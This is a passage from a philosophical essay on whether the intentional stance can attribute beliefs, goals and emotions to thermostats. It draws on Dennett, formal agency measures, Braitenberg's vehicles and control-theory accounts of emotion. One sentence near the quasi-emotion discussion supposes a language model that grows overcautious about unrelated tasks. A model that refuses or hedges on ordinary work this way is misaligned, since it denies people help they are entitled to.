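Dennett does make this comparison for more complicated systems, such as a chess-playing computer built in the Game of Life, where cells on a grid turn on or off according to one simple rule. Such a computer could in principle be built from around ten trillion cells. We could predict what it does next by applying the rule to every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out the best move for white. The second method, which takes the intentional stance, saves an enormous amount of work. In a footnote, Dennett says that predictions from the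 physical stance trump those from the design stance, which in turn trump those from the intentional stance, but that the greater accuracy usually requires an unbearable amount of calculation. For a thermostat, an engineer can get that accuracy with almost no extra calculation.

Dennett also accepts that one set of data can contain two different real patterns, with nothing to settle which is right. McCarthy's example of the candle under the thermostat illustrates this. We can say that the thermostat wants a warm room and the candle has given it a false belief, or that it wants a warm sensor and the candle has given it what it wants. Both descriptions predict that the thermostat will turn off the heat. On Dennett's view, there may be no further fact about whether it has made a mistake.

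### Many kinds of thermostat

The intentional description works better when it has to cover more than one device. In records from a thousand buildings, some controllers might use metal strips and others electronic sensors. Some might switch a boiler on and off, some vary the power of a heater, and some open a vent when the air gets too warm. "Closes a contact below 19°C" would be true of only a few of them. We could write a separate rule for each kind, or we could say that each controller does whatever it can to bring the air to its setting. The second description is much shorter, and it also lets us predict roughly how a kind we have never seen will behave.

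This description no longer gives the exact readings. Dennett allows for this, because we often prefer a simple description that gets some details wrong to a complicated one that gets them right, and both can describe real patterns. The wider the range of devices, the more the simplicity is worth the lost detail.

But an engineer could say the same thing from the design stance, without mentioning desires, by calling them all feedback controllers with a set point. In *True Believers*, Dennett compares the many ways of ordering shares with the many ways of making a spark plug. We don't understand an engine until we realise that many different devices could do the spark plug's job, but nobody concludes that spark plugs have beliefs. Such variety gives us a reason to describe thermostats by their function, but a reason to talk about what they want only if that adds something to the functional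 description.

### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who places himself in Dennett's camp, thinks the relevant variety has to occur in the behaviour of a single creature. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he asks why we should ever explain an animal's behaviour by its beliefs and desires, when chemical explanations are deeper and potentially more precise. One answer is that we often don't know the chemistry. Another is that we can describe the animal however we like. Bennett thinks Dennett often sounds as if he accepts this last answer, which he says "brings thermostats smoothly into the story" and angers some people.

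Bennett prefers a different answer, which he calls the unity condition. Concepts such as belief and desire are legitimate only when they bring together episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. An animal may look for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. Each episode has its own chemical explanation, and no single chemical explanation covers all of them and nothing else. But in every episode the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it.

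He contrasts this with an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it picks up a trace of a certain chemical in the water. One kind of input always produces one kind of movement. Since that rule covers all the facts, we have no reason to say that the animal wants food or thinks that waving will provide it. When an animal is genuinely seeking food, we can't describe the situations in which it acts without mentioning food. They are situations in which it can do something to get food, or situations relevantly similar to those. Bennett includes the similar situations because animals make mistakes.

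The standard thermostat is like the animal with the tentacles, in that a single mechanical explanation displaces the intentional one. The contact closes when the strip bends far enough one way and opens when it bends far enough the other way. This explains every occasion on which the heat comes on or goes off, including the time with the candle. A collection of different thermostats has no such common mechanism, but each thermostat has a simple mechanism of its own, which still displaces the intentional explanation of what it does.

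Dennett's enriched thermostat does much better. It might turn up the heat because it has detected shivering, someone has complained or it has learned that it is in Winnipeg. It might also order fuel or check the weather stripping instead. No single type of input or output covers all these cases, but in each one the device does something likely to keep the room warm.

Bennett agrees with Dennett that being a believer is a matter of degree, but points out that some things can "fall right off the bottom end of the scale". This seems right. Even if a little unity makes something a believer to a small extent, something with no unity of the relevant kind need not be a believer at all. The unity condition is strict enough to exclude any animal, however sensitive, whose behaviour we could reduce to a few fixed responses. It also makes what we should say about an animal depend on how simple an explanation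 we can find.

### Measuring agency

Several research groups have tried to define the intentional stance mathematically. Most of them study goals or agency (roughly, the capacity to steer events towards a goal) and don't discuss emotion.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. A "device" maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" chooses outputs that serve some goal. The method starts with equal odds on each explanation, calculates how probable each makes the observed behaviour, and updates the odds using Bayes' rule. The researchers tested it on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the results below, a lower number means a better explanation.

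| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moved at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The numbers are logarithmic, so the difference of 6.85 for the triangle that went straight to a balloon means odds of more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. Orseau and colleagues didn't test a thermostat, but they discuss one informally. They place it on a "knife edge", because "if temperature is below the command, start heating" is about as simple as "make sure the temperature is close to the command". If the two explanations were equally good, the method would give a probability of one half that the thermostat was an agent.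 That would mean its behaviour gave no reason to prefer either description, not that it was half an agent.

The thermostat's lack of foresight isn't what puts it there. The same paper mentions a network from the Go-playing program AlphaGo that also just reacts to its input. A mechanical description of that network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

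The result for following walls depends on which goals the method considered. These were only the four balloons, so it never tested the hypothesis that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. A thermostat's score would likewise depend on whether the list of goals included a temperature near 20°C. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also notes that *Agents and Devices* used only small gridworlds.

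In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that every system can be interpreted as having a goal and beliefs about its surroundings, though the interpretation may be trivial. They count an interpretation as fitting if the system behaves as an ideally rational agent with that goal and those beliefs would, even if the beliefs are false. They also prove that a system's behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some combination of goal and beliefs if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that the same history of inputs always produces the same output.

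The proof supplies an interpretation of this kind for any deterministic system, including a standard thermostat. In this interpretation, the thermostat believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently end its chance of success. This is a mathematical version of the lectern example. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a belief would ever help to explain a real agent's behaviour, and they say that their framework can't yet identify the better interpretations. Dennett asked for predictive success and not just consistency, so the result doesn't refute him. But it is a problem for anyone who hopes to find agents by looking for behaviour that is optimal for some goal. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether we can separate agents from non-agents in this way, even in principle. Orseau and colleagues have a partial answer, because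 the general version of their method can give less weight to goals that take longer to describe.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result about regulation in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. An observer chooses a "good set" of conditions, such as a room temperature between 19°C and 25°C. A system is a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its surroundings stay within the good set for ever. The theorem shows that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them based on what it senses. For the standard thermostat, a closed contact could count as the belief that the room is no warmer than 21°C, and an open contact as the belief that it is no colder than 19°C. These beliefs differ from the three McCarthy listed, but they fit the same device.

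The beliefs may again be trivial. By this definition, even a lectern is a good regulator of a room that someone else keeps at 20°C. Virgo and colleagues hold a position close to Dennett's, that the goal and the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, but the regularities that make the interpretation possible are real. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), an earlier paper in the same line of research, proposes calling something an agent only in combination with a particular task, which makes the observer's choice part of the terminology.

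MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) take a different approach in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They measure how strongly a system pursues a given goal by how much better we can predict its choices if we assume that it pursues the goal than if we assume that it chooses at random. Because a system may pursue a goal imperfectly, they find the most random behaviour that would achieve each possible level of success, then use whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the system does.

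Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50. A prediction that gives each direction a 50 per cent chance has −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

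We can do the same for a thermostat. Suppose a room is equally likely to be at 18°C or 22°C, the heat can be on or off, and the goal is to move the temperature towards 20°C. The thermostat always makes the right choice, so it also scores 0.69 and is as goal-directed on this measure as the perfect mouse. If we cut its wires, it scores zero, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that nothing can be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. McCarthy would still have said that the disconnected thermostat knew the room was too cold, but the measure covers only goals, not knowledge.

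In its basic form, the measure doesn't distinguish a system that pursues a comfortable room from one that avoids it. A faulty thermostat that heated the room only when it was already too warm would also score 0.69, since its choices are just as far from random. MacDermott and colleagues point out that they could give such a system a negative score.

The score also depends heavily on what we choose to measure. Any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own outputs, so a thermostat stuck in the "on" position is perfectly directed towards being on. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that such a measure can't be objective and shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask, for instance, whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. This criticism is right about the choice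 of model, but it doesn't refute Dennett's claim, because once we have chosen the goal and the possible actions, we don't decide how well they predict the thermostat's behaviour.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise the point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, with a thermostat as their running example. They start from a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that each of these properties depends on a prior choice. We can draw the boundary of a thermostat in several places. We can even say that a broken thermostat with a constant output has the goal of producing that output, unless we have a principle that excludes meaningless goals. They call a set of such choices a reference frame.

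*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. That does not follow, since speed also depends on a frame of reference and is still objective. But physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues say they have not yet rigorously defined their frames. Until someone does, two people who disagree about a thermostat may be unable to tell whether they disagree about the device or have merely chosen different frames. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), for example, holds that a thermostat is not an agent, because it compares the temperature with its set point but does not appraise what the difference means.

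## Whether a stance can reveal emotions as well as beliefs

In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1981) lists hopes and fears alongside beliefs and desires among the states we can ascribe from the intentional stance. But the method uses only beliefs and desires. A rational agent that wants to live and believes a bridge is unsafe will stay off it whether or not it is afraid. We usually mention fear because someone also can't look down, snaps at a companion, or still refuses to cross after an engineer has shown that the bridge is sound.

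Dennett's own examples show a limit of the intentional stance. If a man believes a gun is loaded, his belief makes it reasonable to throw himself to the floor. If the same belief gives him a heart attack, it causes the attack but doesn't make it reasonable. Dennett treats a shudder at the thought of a narrow escape from a rattlesnake like the heart attack. We could predict the dive to the floor by asking what it would be rational to do, but to predict the shudder we need to know how people are built, or at least how such thoughts have affected them before.

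Dennett allows for departures from rationality. A chess player starts by assuming that a new opponent will make sensible moves, then looks for weaknesses, and we do much the same when an acquaintance turns out to be unreasonable about one topic. But this treats each weakness as a separate exception. A stance for emotions would have to predict exceptions that occur together. Suppose a woman who was once bitten by a dog startles at barking on the radio, overestimates how often dogs attack people, and can't concentrate while one is in the room. "She is afraid of dogs" covers all three and leads us to expect other effects we haven't seen yet. Fear can also be sensible, as when someone backs away from a bear, but the person's beliefs and desires already predict that action, so such cases don't test whether attributing fear improves the prediction.

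Most people think of fear as something we feel. If we judge a stance only by how well it predicts behaviour, it might capture how frightened creatures act but miss the feeling.

The standard thermostat always does what a rational agent with its beliefs and goal would do, so taking a stance that also attributes emotions to it would explain nothing further about its behavior. Machines that move around are a better test of whether such a stance can reveal emotions.

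### Braitenberg's vehicles

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary machines in his book *Vehicles* (1984). Smart (2020), in *Planet Braitenberg*, calls them simple robotic platforms for thought experiments and says their behaviour comes from a simple control system interacting with suitably placed sensors and motors.

The simplest vehicle has one sensor and one motor, and it runs faster the more the sensor detects. If the sensor responds to heat, the vehicle moves quickly through warm places and slowly through cold ones, so it seems to like the cold. If it crosses a warm stretch and a cold stretch of equal length, and moves three times as fast in the warm one, it will spend three quarters of its time in the cold, though it never steers towards the cold.

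The next vehicles have a sensor and a driven wheel on each side. Brighter light on a sensor makes the wheel it is wired to turn faster. Braitenberg attributes fear to the version in which each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, and aggression to the version in which the wires cross. How sharply either vehicle turns depends on the difference between its wheel speeds:

turning rate = (right wheel speed − left wheel speed) / distance between the wheels

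Suppose the wheels are 10 centimetres apart and a light ahead and to the left drives one wheel at 6 centimetres per second and the other at 4. In the fearful vehicle the left wheel is faster, so the turning rate is −0.2 radians per second, or about 11 degrees per second, where a positive rate is a turn to the left and a negative rate is a turn to the right. As it turns away, less light reaches its sensors and it slows down, so it spends most of its time in dim places. In the aggressive vehicle the right wheel is faster, so it turns left at the same rate, speeds up as the light gets brighter, and runs into the lamp.

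Calling the vehicle afraid gives someone who has never seen its wiring diagram a rough prediction that it will get away from lights. The word adds nothing about the vehicle's movements for someone who knows the wiring, and it can mislead. If the lamp is directly ahead, both sensors receive the same amount of light and both wheels turn equally fast, so the vehicle drives straight at the lamp, faster and faster, unless a bump knocks it off course. Anyone who took the fear seriously would have expected it to turn back. If we switch the lamp off, the vehicle has nothing to flee from and keeps no trace of having fled, whereas a frightened animal might stay hidden for some time.

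The label "aggression" is no better justified. The aggressive vehicle rushes at the light, but so does a moth. If we replaced the lamp with a glowing charging point, the same movement would look like hunger. The wiring is the same in each case, and our choice of word depends on what we imagine the light to be.

Braitenberg knew that people would be tempted to use psychological language for vehicles that contain only what their designer put there. He called the lesson about method he drew from this the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. As *Braitenberg Vehicles*, the notes to a software simulator of the machines, explains, guessing an internal structure from behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that produces it. Two wires could be enough to make a beetle scuttle away from a torch, though someone watching might suppose that it recognises danger and wants to hide. This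 doesn't show that the beetle has only two wires. A single kind of behaviour is weak evidence of fear, but we could look for better evidence by pointing the torch at the beetle head-on, switching the torch off, or putting food in the light, and seeing whether the beetle changes tactics.

### The angry triangle

People find emotions in things much simpler than Braitenberg's vehicles. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) twice showed each of three groups of undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a section that opened like a door. The shapes were pieces of cardboard that the experimenters moved a short distance between exposures.

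| Group | Film | Instructions | Saw living beings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 women | Forwards | Write down what happened | 33 |
| 36 women | Forwards | Interpret the movements as actions of persons, then answer ten questions | 36 |
| 44 women | Backwards | Interpret the movements as actions of persons, then answer four questions | 42 |

The first group matters most here because nobody had told them to see the shapes as people. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. Nineteen told a connected story. In one, the large triangle was a man so blinded by rage and frustration that he couldn't open his own door.

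The second group gave very similar answers. Thirty-five of the 36 described the large triangle with words such as aggressive, mean or bad-tempered. Thirty-three said that the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear, and 34 said that the large triangle broke the house because it was angry that the others had escaped. However, only eight described the small triangle and the disc as elated or joyful after shutting the large triangle in.

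When Heider and Simmel ran the film backwards, viewers' stories varied more but were still about people. One woman saw a prisoner escaping an executioner, and another saw parents quarrelling over a child. The large triangle had struck the small one in the original, but in reverse the small one seemed to strike the large one. *Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019), a study that used similar cartoons, says that people almost inevitably see the original shapes as rational agents with beliefs and desires.

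The viewers saw a pattern that was real in Dennett's sense. Heider and Simmel used words such as "chases" and "fight" in their own summary of the film, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. But they had put that pattern into the movements by hand. To be angry, the triangle would need a state that affects what it does when circumstances change, and it had no such state. If someone had propped the cardboard door shut, the triangle would have pushed harder only if an experimenter had moved it that way.

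A thermostat does better on this test than the triangle, because it responds when someone opens a window, just as Braitenberg's vehicles respond when someone moves the lamp. Yet people describe the cardboard triangle in much richer emotional terms than a thermostat, apparently because it moves around and meets other shapes. So people's readiness or reluctance to see an emotion in something is poor evidence of whether it has one. The triviality objection relies on our confidence that a thermostat has no emotion, but some of that confidence may come from the fact that a thermostat doesn't move.

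### The phenomenal stance

Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack (2006) proposed that people also take a "phenomenal stance" towards things, which means seeing them as able to feel. They tie this stance to moral concern. Seeing that a thing can be hurt is different from working out what it wants.

In a paper with Andreas Roepstorff, Jack and Robbins argue that people have a specialised system for thinking about phenomenal states. They think this system produces a cognitive illusion that consciousness poses a special problem for science. Experiments by Knobe and Prinz, in *Intuitions about consciousness*, also suggest that we think about felt states differently, because when people decide whether something has one, they are unusually sensitive to purely physical facts about it, and not only to how it functions. If so, a thermostat made of living tissue might strike people as more capable of discomfort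 than a metal one that worked in exactly the same way.

Dennett also separates prediction from moral concern, but he bases moral concern on a commitment to a rational agent, whereas Robbins and Jack base it on feeling. A hunter can stalk a tiger by asking what he would do if someone were hunting him. He is then taking the intentional stance towards the tiger, and Dennett thinks it would be hard to convict him of immorality or inconsistency for that reason alone. Dennett adds a "personal stance", which is roughly the intentional stance plus a moral commitment. He thinks we choose this commitment relative to our ends and can't prove it right or wrong.

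Both accounts let us say that the thermostat wants a warmer room without our feeling sorry for it. Feeling sorry for it would require the phenomenal stance, which has no obvious test of success here. Suppose one householder sees the thermostat as suffering from the cold and another sees it as a switch. Both expect the heat to come on at the same temperature. They differ only in how they respond, since the first might feel guilty about leaving the door open. The intentional stance can reveal a pattern because its predictions can fail. If the phenomenal stance yields no predictions of its own about a thermostat, then taking it is evidence about the householder, and we would need some other reason to think that the thermostat feels anything.

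### Flowers, weeds and emotions

*Emotions Are Real*, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett (2012), gives perceivers a larger role. Plants exist whether or not anyone looks at them, but nothing in a plant's molecules makes it a flower or a weed. A rose bush in a vegetable patch is a weed, and a dandelion in a bouquet can be a flower. These categories are real and affect what happens to the plant, but they depend on people who share the concepts.

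Barrett borrows the formula "X counts as Y in context C" from John Searle's later work on social reality. For emotion, X is a physical change, such as a rise in blood pressure or a scowl, and Y is an emotion, such as anger. C is what someone's brain supplies when it uses its concept of anger to make sense of the change. X then has functions that it couldn't have by its physical nature alone. For instance, it can pressure other people to apologise or help them predict what the angry person is likely to do.

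Part of Barrett's evidence is that no single behaviour corresponds to fear, even in rats. A rat that can move around avoids the place where a threat might be. If it can't escape, it may kick bedding at the threat or attack it. Different neural circuits control different defensive responses, and Barrett asks which one would be the fear circuit. She concludes that freezing reveals the nature of fear only if we have already defined fear as freezing.

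Someone who favours Dennett's approach could draw a different conclusion from the same rats. Jonathan Bennett argued that mental concepts are legitimate when they unite episodes that no single mechanism explains. Avoiding, kicking and biting have different mechanisms but are all responses to danger, so ascribing fear to the rats might be useful precisely because there is no fear circuit. Braitenberg's fearful vehicle, by contrast, has one mechanism and one response.

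Barrett considers the question "Is a growling dog angry?" meaningless until we say from whose perspective. The dog may be angry from a human observer's perspective, but anger doesn't exist from the dog's own perspective, though she thinks the dog does have states of affect. Similarly, if a householder really sees a thermostat's closed contact as unhappiness, a perception of unhappiness exists for the householder. The thermostat has no concepts, so nothing counts as unhappiness for it, and Barrett's account gives us no reason to attribute to it the affect she attributes to the dog.

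Even the householder's perception requires a concept that people share and whose functions they agree on, although they needn't agree about each case. We share a concept of unhappiness, but we have no settled practice of applying it to thermostats. If "the thermostat is unhappy" became the normal way to ask someone to shut a window, the thermostat's unhappiness would be about as real as a dandelion's being a weed. That is a respectable kind of reality, but it would depend on facts about the household.

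Barrett's view differs here from a stance-relative account like Dennett's. Dennett thinks a pattern can be there even if nobody takes the stance that would reveal it. For Barrett, an emotion doesn't exist until someone categorises a physical change as one. If a patient calls an episode anger and the therapist calls it sadness, she says neither is more real, although one may fit their culture's norms better. This is plausible when two people are interpreting the same complicated episode. With a thermostat, it lets us say that the householder has broken with custom, but not that they are mistaken about the device.

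### Dennett on pain

Pain seems to be the clearest case of a feeling that is either present or absent. In *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, Dennett (1978) argues that our concept of pain is not coherent enough to settle whether a machine feels it.

Dennett first imagines a program that simulates pain. We type in that an anvil has fallen on someone's foot, and the computer describes the screaming, the hopping and the lasting memory. A sceptic objects that the program only describes pain, so Dennett makes it the control system of a robot that trembles, whimpers and says where it hurts. The sceptic still says the pain itself is missing. Dennett asks what would count as adding it, and finds that our ordinary beliefs about pain give conflicting answers.

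Two of these beliefs are especially firm: that if you believe you are in pain, you are in pain, and that pain is necessarily awful. Together they imply that anyone who believes they are in pain is undergoing something awful. But some patients who have had morphine or a lobotomy say they are in pain, and even rank their pains by intensity, while apparently not minding them. We could insist that these patients don't really believe what they say. Dennett accepts that this preserves both beliefs, but only by allowing that we could be wrong about whether we believe we are in pain.

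If no consistent theory can fit all our intuitions about pain, there is no true theory of pain that a robot could be built to satisfy. The same reasoning would show that no human being has ever been in pain. Dennett calls that conclusion outrageous and says the burden of proof protects us from it, since we require any adequate theory of pain to cover normal people but don't require it to cover robots. He recommends that we stop looking for essential features and identify pain with whatever state brain scientists find that normally produces the normal effects, if they find one. A robot could in principle have a state that fits such a theory. He adds that thoughtful people would refrain from kicking the robot even before our intuitions caught up with the theory.

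By Dennett's argument, nothing satisfies all of the ordinary concept of pain, so a thermostat's failure to satisfy it isn't enough to show that the thermostat can't be in pain. Dennett's robot reproduces a great many of pain's normal causes and effects, and the puzzle is whether something is still missing. The thermostat, however, would fail to satisfy any reasonable revision of the concept, because it has no memory of being cold, no attention for the cold to distract, and nothing that the cold damages.

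Emotion words may need some repair too. We call fear a feeling, but we also say that someone has been afraid of flying for twenty years, even during dreamless sleep. This conflict is milder than the one Dennett finds in pain, because we can distinguish a lasting tendency to be afraid from episodes of feeling afraid. The sleeper's fear is a tendency to have such episodes. A thermostat has a lasting tendency to respond to cold, but without such episodes this is only a tendency to switch on the heat, not a fear of the cold in the sense that applies to the sleeper.

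### Would quasi-emotions follow?

David Chalmers has recently suggested a way to use a stance without deciding what it reveals. Interpretivists hold that a system believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Chalmers uses this definition for a new term, "quasi-belief". Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that this quasi-interpretivism only stipulates what "quasi-belief" means and is not a theory of belief. It leaves open whether the system also has real beliefs.

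Chalmers designed the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" for language models. In his *Selfridge Lecture* at Lehigh University, he argued that the models we talk to are "at least quasi-agents" that have both. Congdon finds the vocabulary useful and says, for example, that the AI model Claude seems to quasi-believe in the importance of animal welfare. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely. The vocabulary avoids this common complaint, because someone who ascribes only quasi-beliefs hasn't yet ascribed any mental states.

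The thermostat can have quasi-beliefs in the same sense. In a room at 18°C, we can interpret it as believing that the room is too cold, so it quasi-believes this, even if Searle is right that thermostats have no beliefs. We could similarly define a system as having a quasi-fear of something if we can interpret its behaviour as fear of that thing, but "quasi-fear" would be a less useful term than "quasi-belief" for two reasons.

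We have a rough method for attributing beliefs and desires, which is to look for those that would make the behaviour rational, but we have no comparable method for fear. If a system has quasi-fear whenever observers readily see fear in it, then Heider and Simmel's disc had a quasi-fear of the large triangle, and any piece of cardboard could have quasi-emotions if it were filmed skilfully enough. To exclude the disc, we could require that attributing fear help us predict how the system would behave in new circumstances. Braitenberg's fearful vehicle would then pass some tests but fail when the lamp is straight ahead.

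The other reason is that the prefix "quasi-" removes more from fear than from belief. Many people would accept that someone can believe Paris is in France without feeling anything, so a quasi-belief may be quite close to a belief. But a quasi-fear leaves open whether the system feels afraid, which is what most people who ask about a machine's fear want to know.

We might still be justified in attributing "quasi-anxiety" to a language model that writes anxious messages, checks its work too often and becomes overcautious about unrelated tasks, because the term would connect behaviors that its quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires don't. The standard thermostat shows no such pattern, so attributing a quasi-fear of the cold to it wouldn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from its quasi-belief and quasi-desire.

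## Emotion defined as a controller's error signal

Some writers influenced by control theory look at a system's mechanism, whereas a stance can reveal only patterns in what the system does. They identify emotion with a quantity that a controller uses. Simple machines use the same kind of quantity, so these writers come close to saying that a thermostat contains what emotions are made of.

### Drives as thermostats

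*The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), by a group of science bloggers writing as Slime Mold Time Mold, is the boldest of these accounts. It begins with a thermostat set to 72°F. If the thermostat's sensor reads 68°F, a part called the comparator produces an error signal of −4°F, and the furnace runs until the error is zero.

The bloggers think bodily drives work the same way. The human brain keeps the concentration of blood plasma at about 280 to 295 milliosmoles per kilogram, and when the plasma becomes too concentrated, people drink. Drinking returns the concentration to that range, but it reduces thirst to zero. The bloggers hold that whatever a control system drives towards zero must be its error signal, so they identify thirst as the error signal. By the same reasoning, pain is the error signal of a system that limits injury, and fear is the error signal of a system that compares perceived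 danger with an acceptable level. Shame is probably what people feel when a similar system detects that their status is too low.

This leads to a definition of an emotion as "the error signal in a behavioral biological control system." The word "behavioral" excludes systems such as the one that regulates copper in the blood, which works without our doing anything. On this definition, hunger, tiredness and needing to pee count as emotions, along with fear, anger and disgust.

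A person has many of these control systems, which Slime Mold Time Mold calls governors, and they often require incompatible actions. The blog suggests that governors vote on what to do next, and that a governor with a larger error has more votes, so someone who is slightly hungry and very tired goes to bed. Votes below some minimum don't count, which is why people don't go out to eat whenever they are a tiny bit hungry. An action also has to win by a clear margin. If drinking coffee gets 151 votes and running for the bus gets 152, the person does neither and misses the bus.

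The bloggers admit that this part is speculative. People avoid touching an electric fence even when nothing hurts, although the pain governor's error is then zero and it should have no votes. The bloggers suggest that governors may vote according to how much an action would change their error. That fits the behaviour, but it causes some trouble for their definition of emotion, because a governor can then affect what someone does while its emotion is, by definition, absent.

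The definition also implies that happiness isn't an emotion, since people don't try to reduce their happiness to zero. Slime Mold Time Mold accept this. They think happiness results when a governor corrects an error, and that a larger or faster correction produces more. On a hot day, a glass of iced water gives more pleasure if we drink it all at once than if we sip it for an hour. They think happiness may help people decide whether to change their habits. Someone who is often happy is correcting errors reliably and should carry on, while someone who is rarely happy should try something new.

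A standard thermostat has nothing like this, because it doesn't register how cold the room was or how quickly it warmed.

### From cows to thermostats

The word "biological" in the definition excludes thermostats, but the bloggers don't explain why it belongs there. They even write that if someone tied a string around a thermostat's metal coil so that it always read 60°F, the system would "experience a large error signal", though "experience" may be a figure of speech.

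Slime Mold Time Mold's argument about animals makes the exclusion harder to defend. They assume that a cow has a governor that keeps it safe, and that the governor's error signal grows with danger and makes the cow behave much as we do when we are afraid. They conclude that we have about as much reason to think the cow feels fear as to think other people do. They contrast the cow with an imaginary arthropod that freezes for exactly 2.5 seconds whenever a shadow passes over it and has no other response to danger. The arthropod probably feels nothing like fear, because it responds to a stimulus without controlling anything.

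The thermostat is more like the cow, because it keeps heating until the room is warm, even if someone opens a window. But the cow also resembles us in its body and brain. The bloggers extend their argument to any creature that uses the same algorithms as we do for the same purpose. If the algorithm is enough, it shouldn't matter whether the system is alive. If biological similarity is also necessary, the argument is weaker for squid and clams. Even if the algorithm is enough, a thermostat wouldn't feel fear, because it doesn't control danger. The best candidate would be feeling cold, which the bloggers also count as an emotion.

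The control theorist William Powers, whose work the bloggers cite, gives the body a larger role. *On emotions and PCT* (2007) applies perceptual control theory, his account of behaviour as the control of perceptions. Powers thinks an error in a high-level control system both moves the muscles and acts through the hypothalamus and glands to prepare the body for action, for instance by raising the heart rate. In his view, feelings are mostly perceptions of this preparation. The body uses the energy if we can act, but if something prevents us, the energy goes unused and we experience this as unpleasant.

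Powers says that emotions exist whenever there is an error signal, though we use emotion words only when the error is large enough to matter to us. That claim alone would give thermostats emotions. But his explanation of feelings also requires a body that prepares for action and a system that perceives the preparation. A boiler that heats up while a stuck valve keeps its water from the radiators is roughly like a body that has prepared energy for action but can't use it. The thermostat on the wall doesn't sense the state of the boiler, so it has nothing analogous to the feeling.

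### How fast the error shrinks

The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier also built on Powers's work, but they based affect on progress. As they explain with co-authors in *Self-Regulation Processes and Health* (2006), by Rasmussen, Wrosch and colleagues, people have one feedback loop that reduces the distance to a goal and a second that checks how well the first is doing. Positive feelings mean that we are doing better than we need to, and negative feelings mean that we are doing worse. Carver (2015), in *Control Processes, Priority Management, and Affective Dynamics*, describes affect as the error signal of this second loop. So affect is still an error, but the error is in the rate of progress:

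affect = actual rate of progress − expected rate of progress

Suppose a controller has a set point of 20°C. The room is at 16°C and warming by 0.5°C a minute, while the expected rate is 0.8°C a minute. The size of the error is 4°C, so on the bloggers' account, if we ignore the word "biological", there is an emotion of strength 4. On Carver and Scheier's account, affect is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which is slightly negative although the room is getting warmer.

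*Cybernetic Control Processes and the Self-Regulation of Behavior*, a chapter on this model, identifies two predictions that distinguish the model from other theories. The first is that positive feelings lead people to coast. Someone who is ahead of schedule can ease off and attend to another goal, whereas we might expect pleasure to make people try harder. The second is that pursuing something and avoiding something can each produce both good and bad feelings. Someone escaping a threat can feel good if the escape is going well enough.

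The bloggers, like Carver and Scheier, think that faster corrections feel better. But their account of happiness has no expected rate of correction, so even a slow correction produces some happiness. They also exclude from emotion roughly what Carver and Scheier regard as affect.

Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, also do without an expected rate. Free energy measures how badly a system's model of the world fits what it senses, and it is never lower than the system's surprise, meaning how improbable those sensations are according to the model. Joffily and Coricelli define valence as the negative of the rate at which free energy changes:

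valence = −dF/dt

Valence is therefore positive whenever free energy is falling. In this framework, creatures act to make their sensations match their expectations, so we can treat 20°C as the controller's expected temperature. Under simplifying assumptions, half the square of the error can stand in for free energy. At 16°C, this is 4²/2 = 8, and it is falling by 4 × 0.5 = 2 a minute, so valence is +2.

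The table compares the three accounts in this room and in three variations. The numbers in the last two columns are in different units, so only their signs are comparable.

| Room | Change per minute | Error | Affect, if expected rate is 0.8 | Valence from free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16°C | Warms by 0.5°C | 4 | −0.3 | +2 |
| 16°C | Warms by 1°C | 4 | +0.2 | +4 |
| 16°C | None | 4 | −0.8 | 0 |
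| 19°C | Cools by 0.5°C | 1 | −1.3 | −0.5 |

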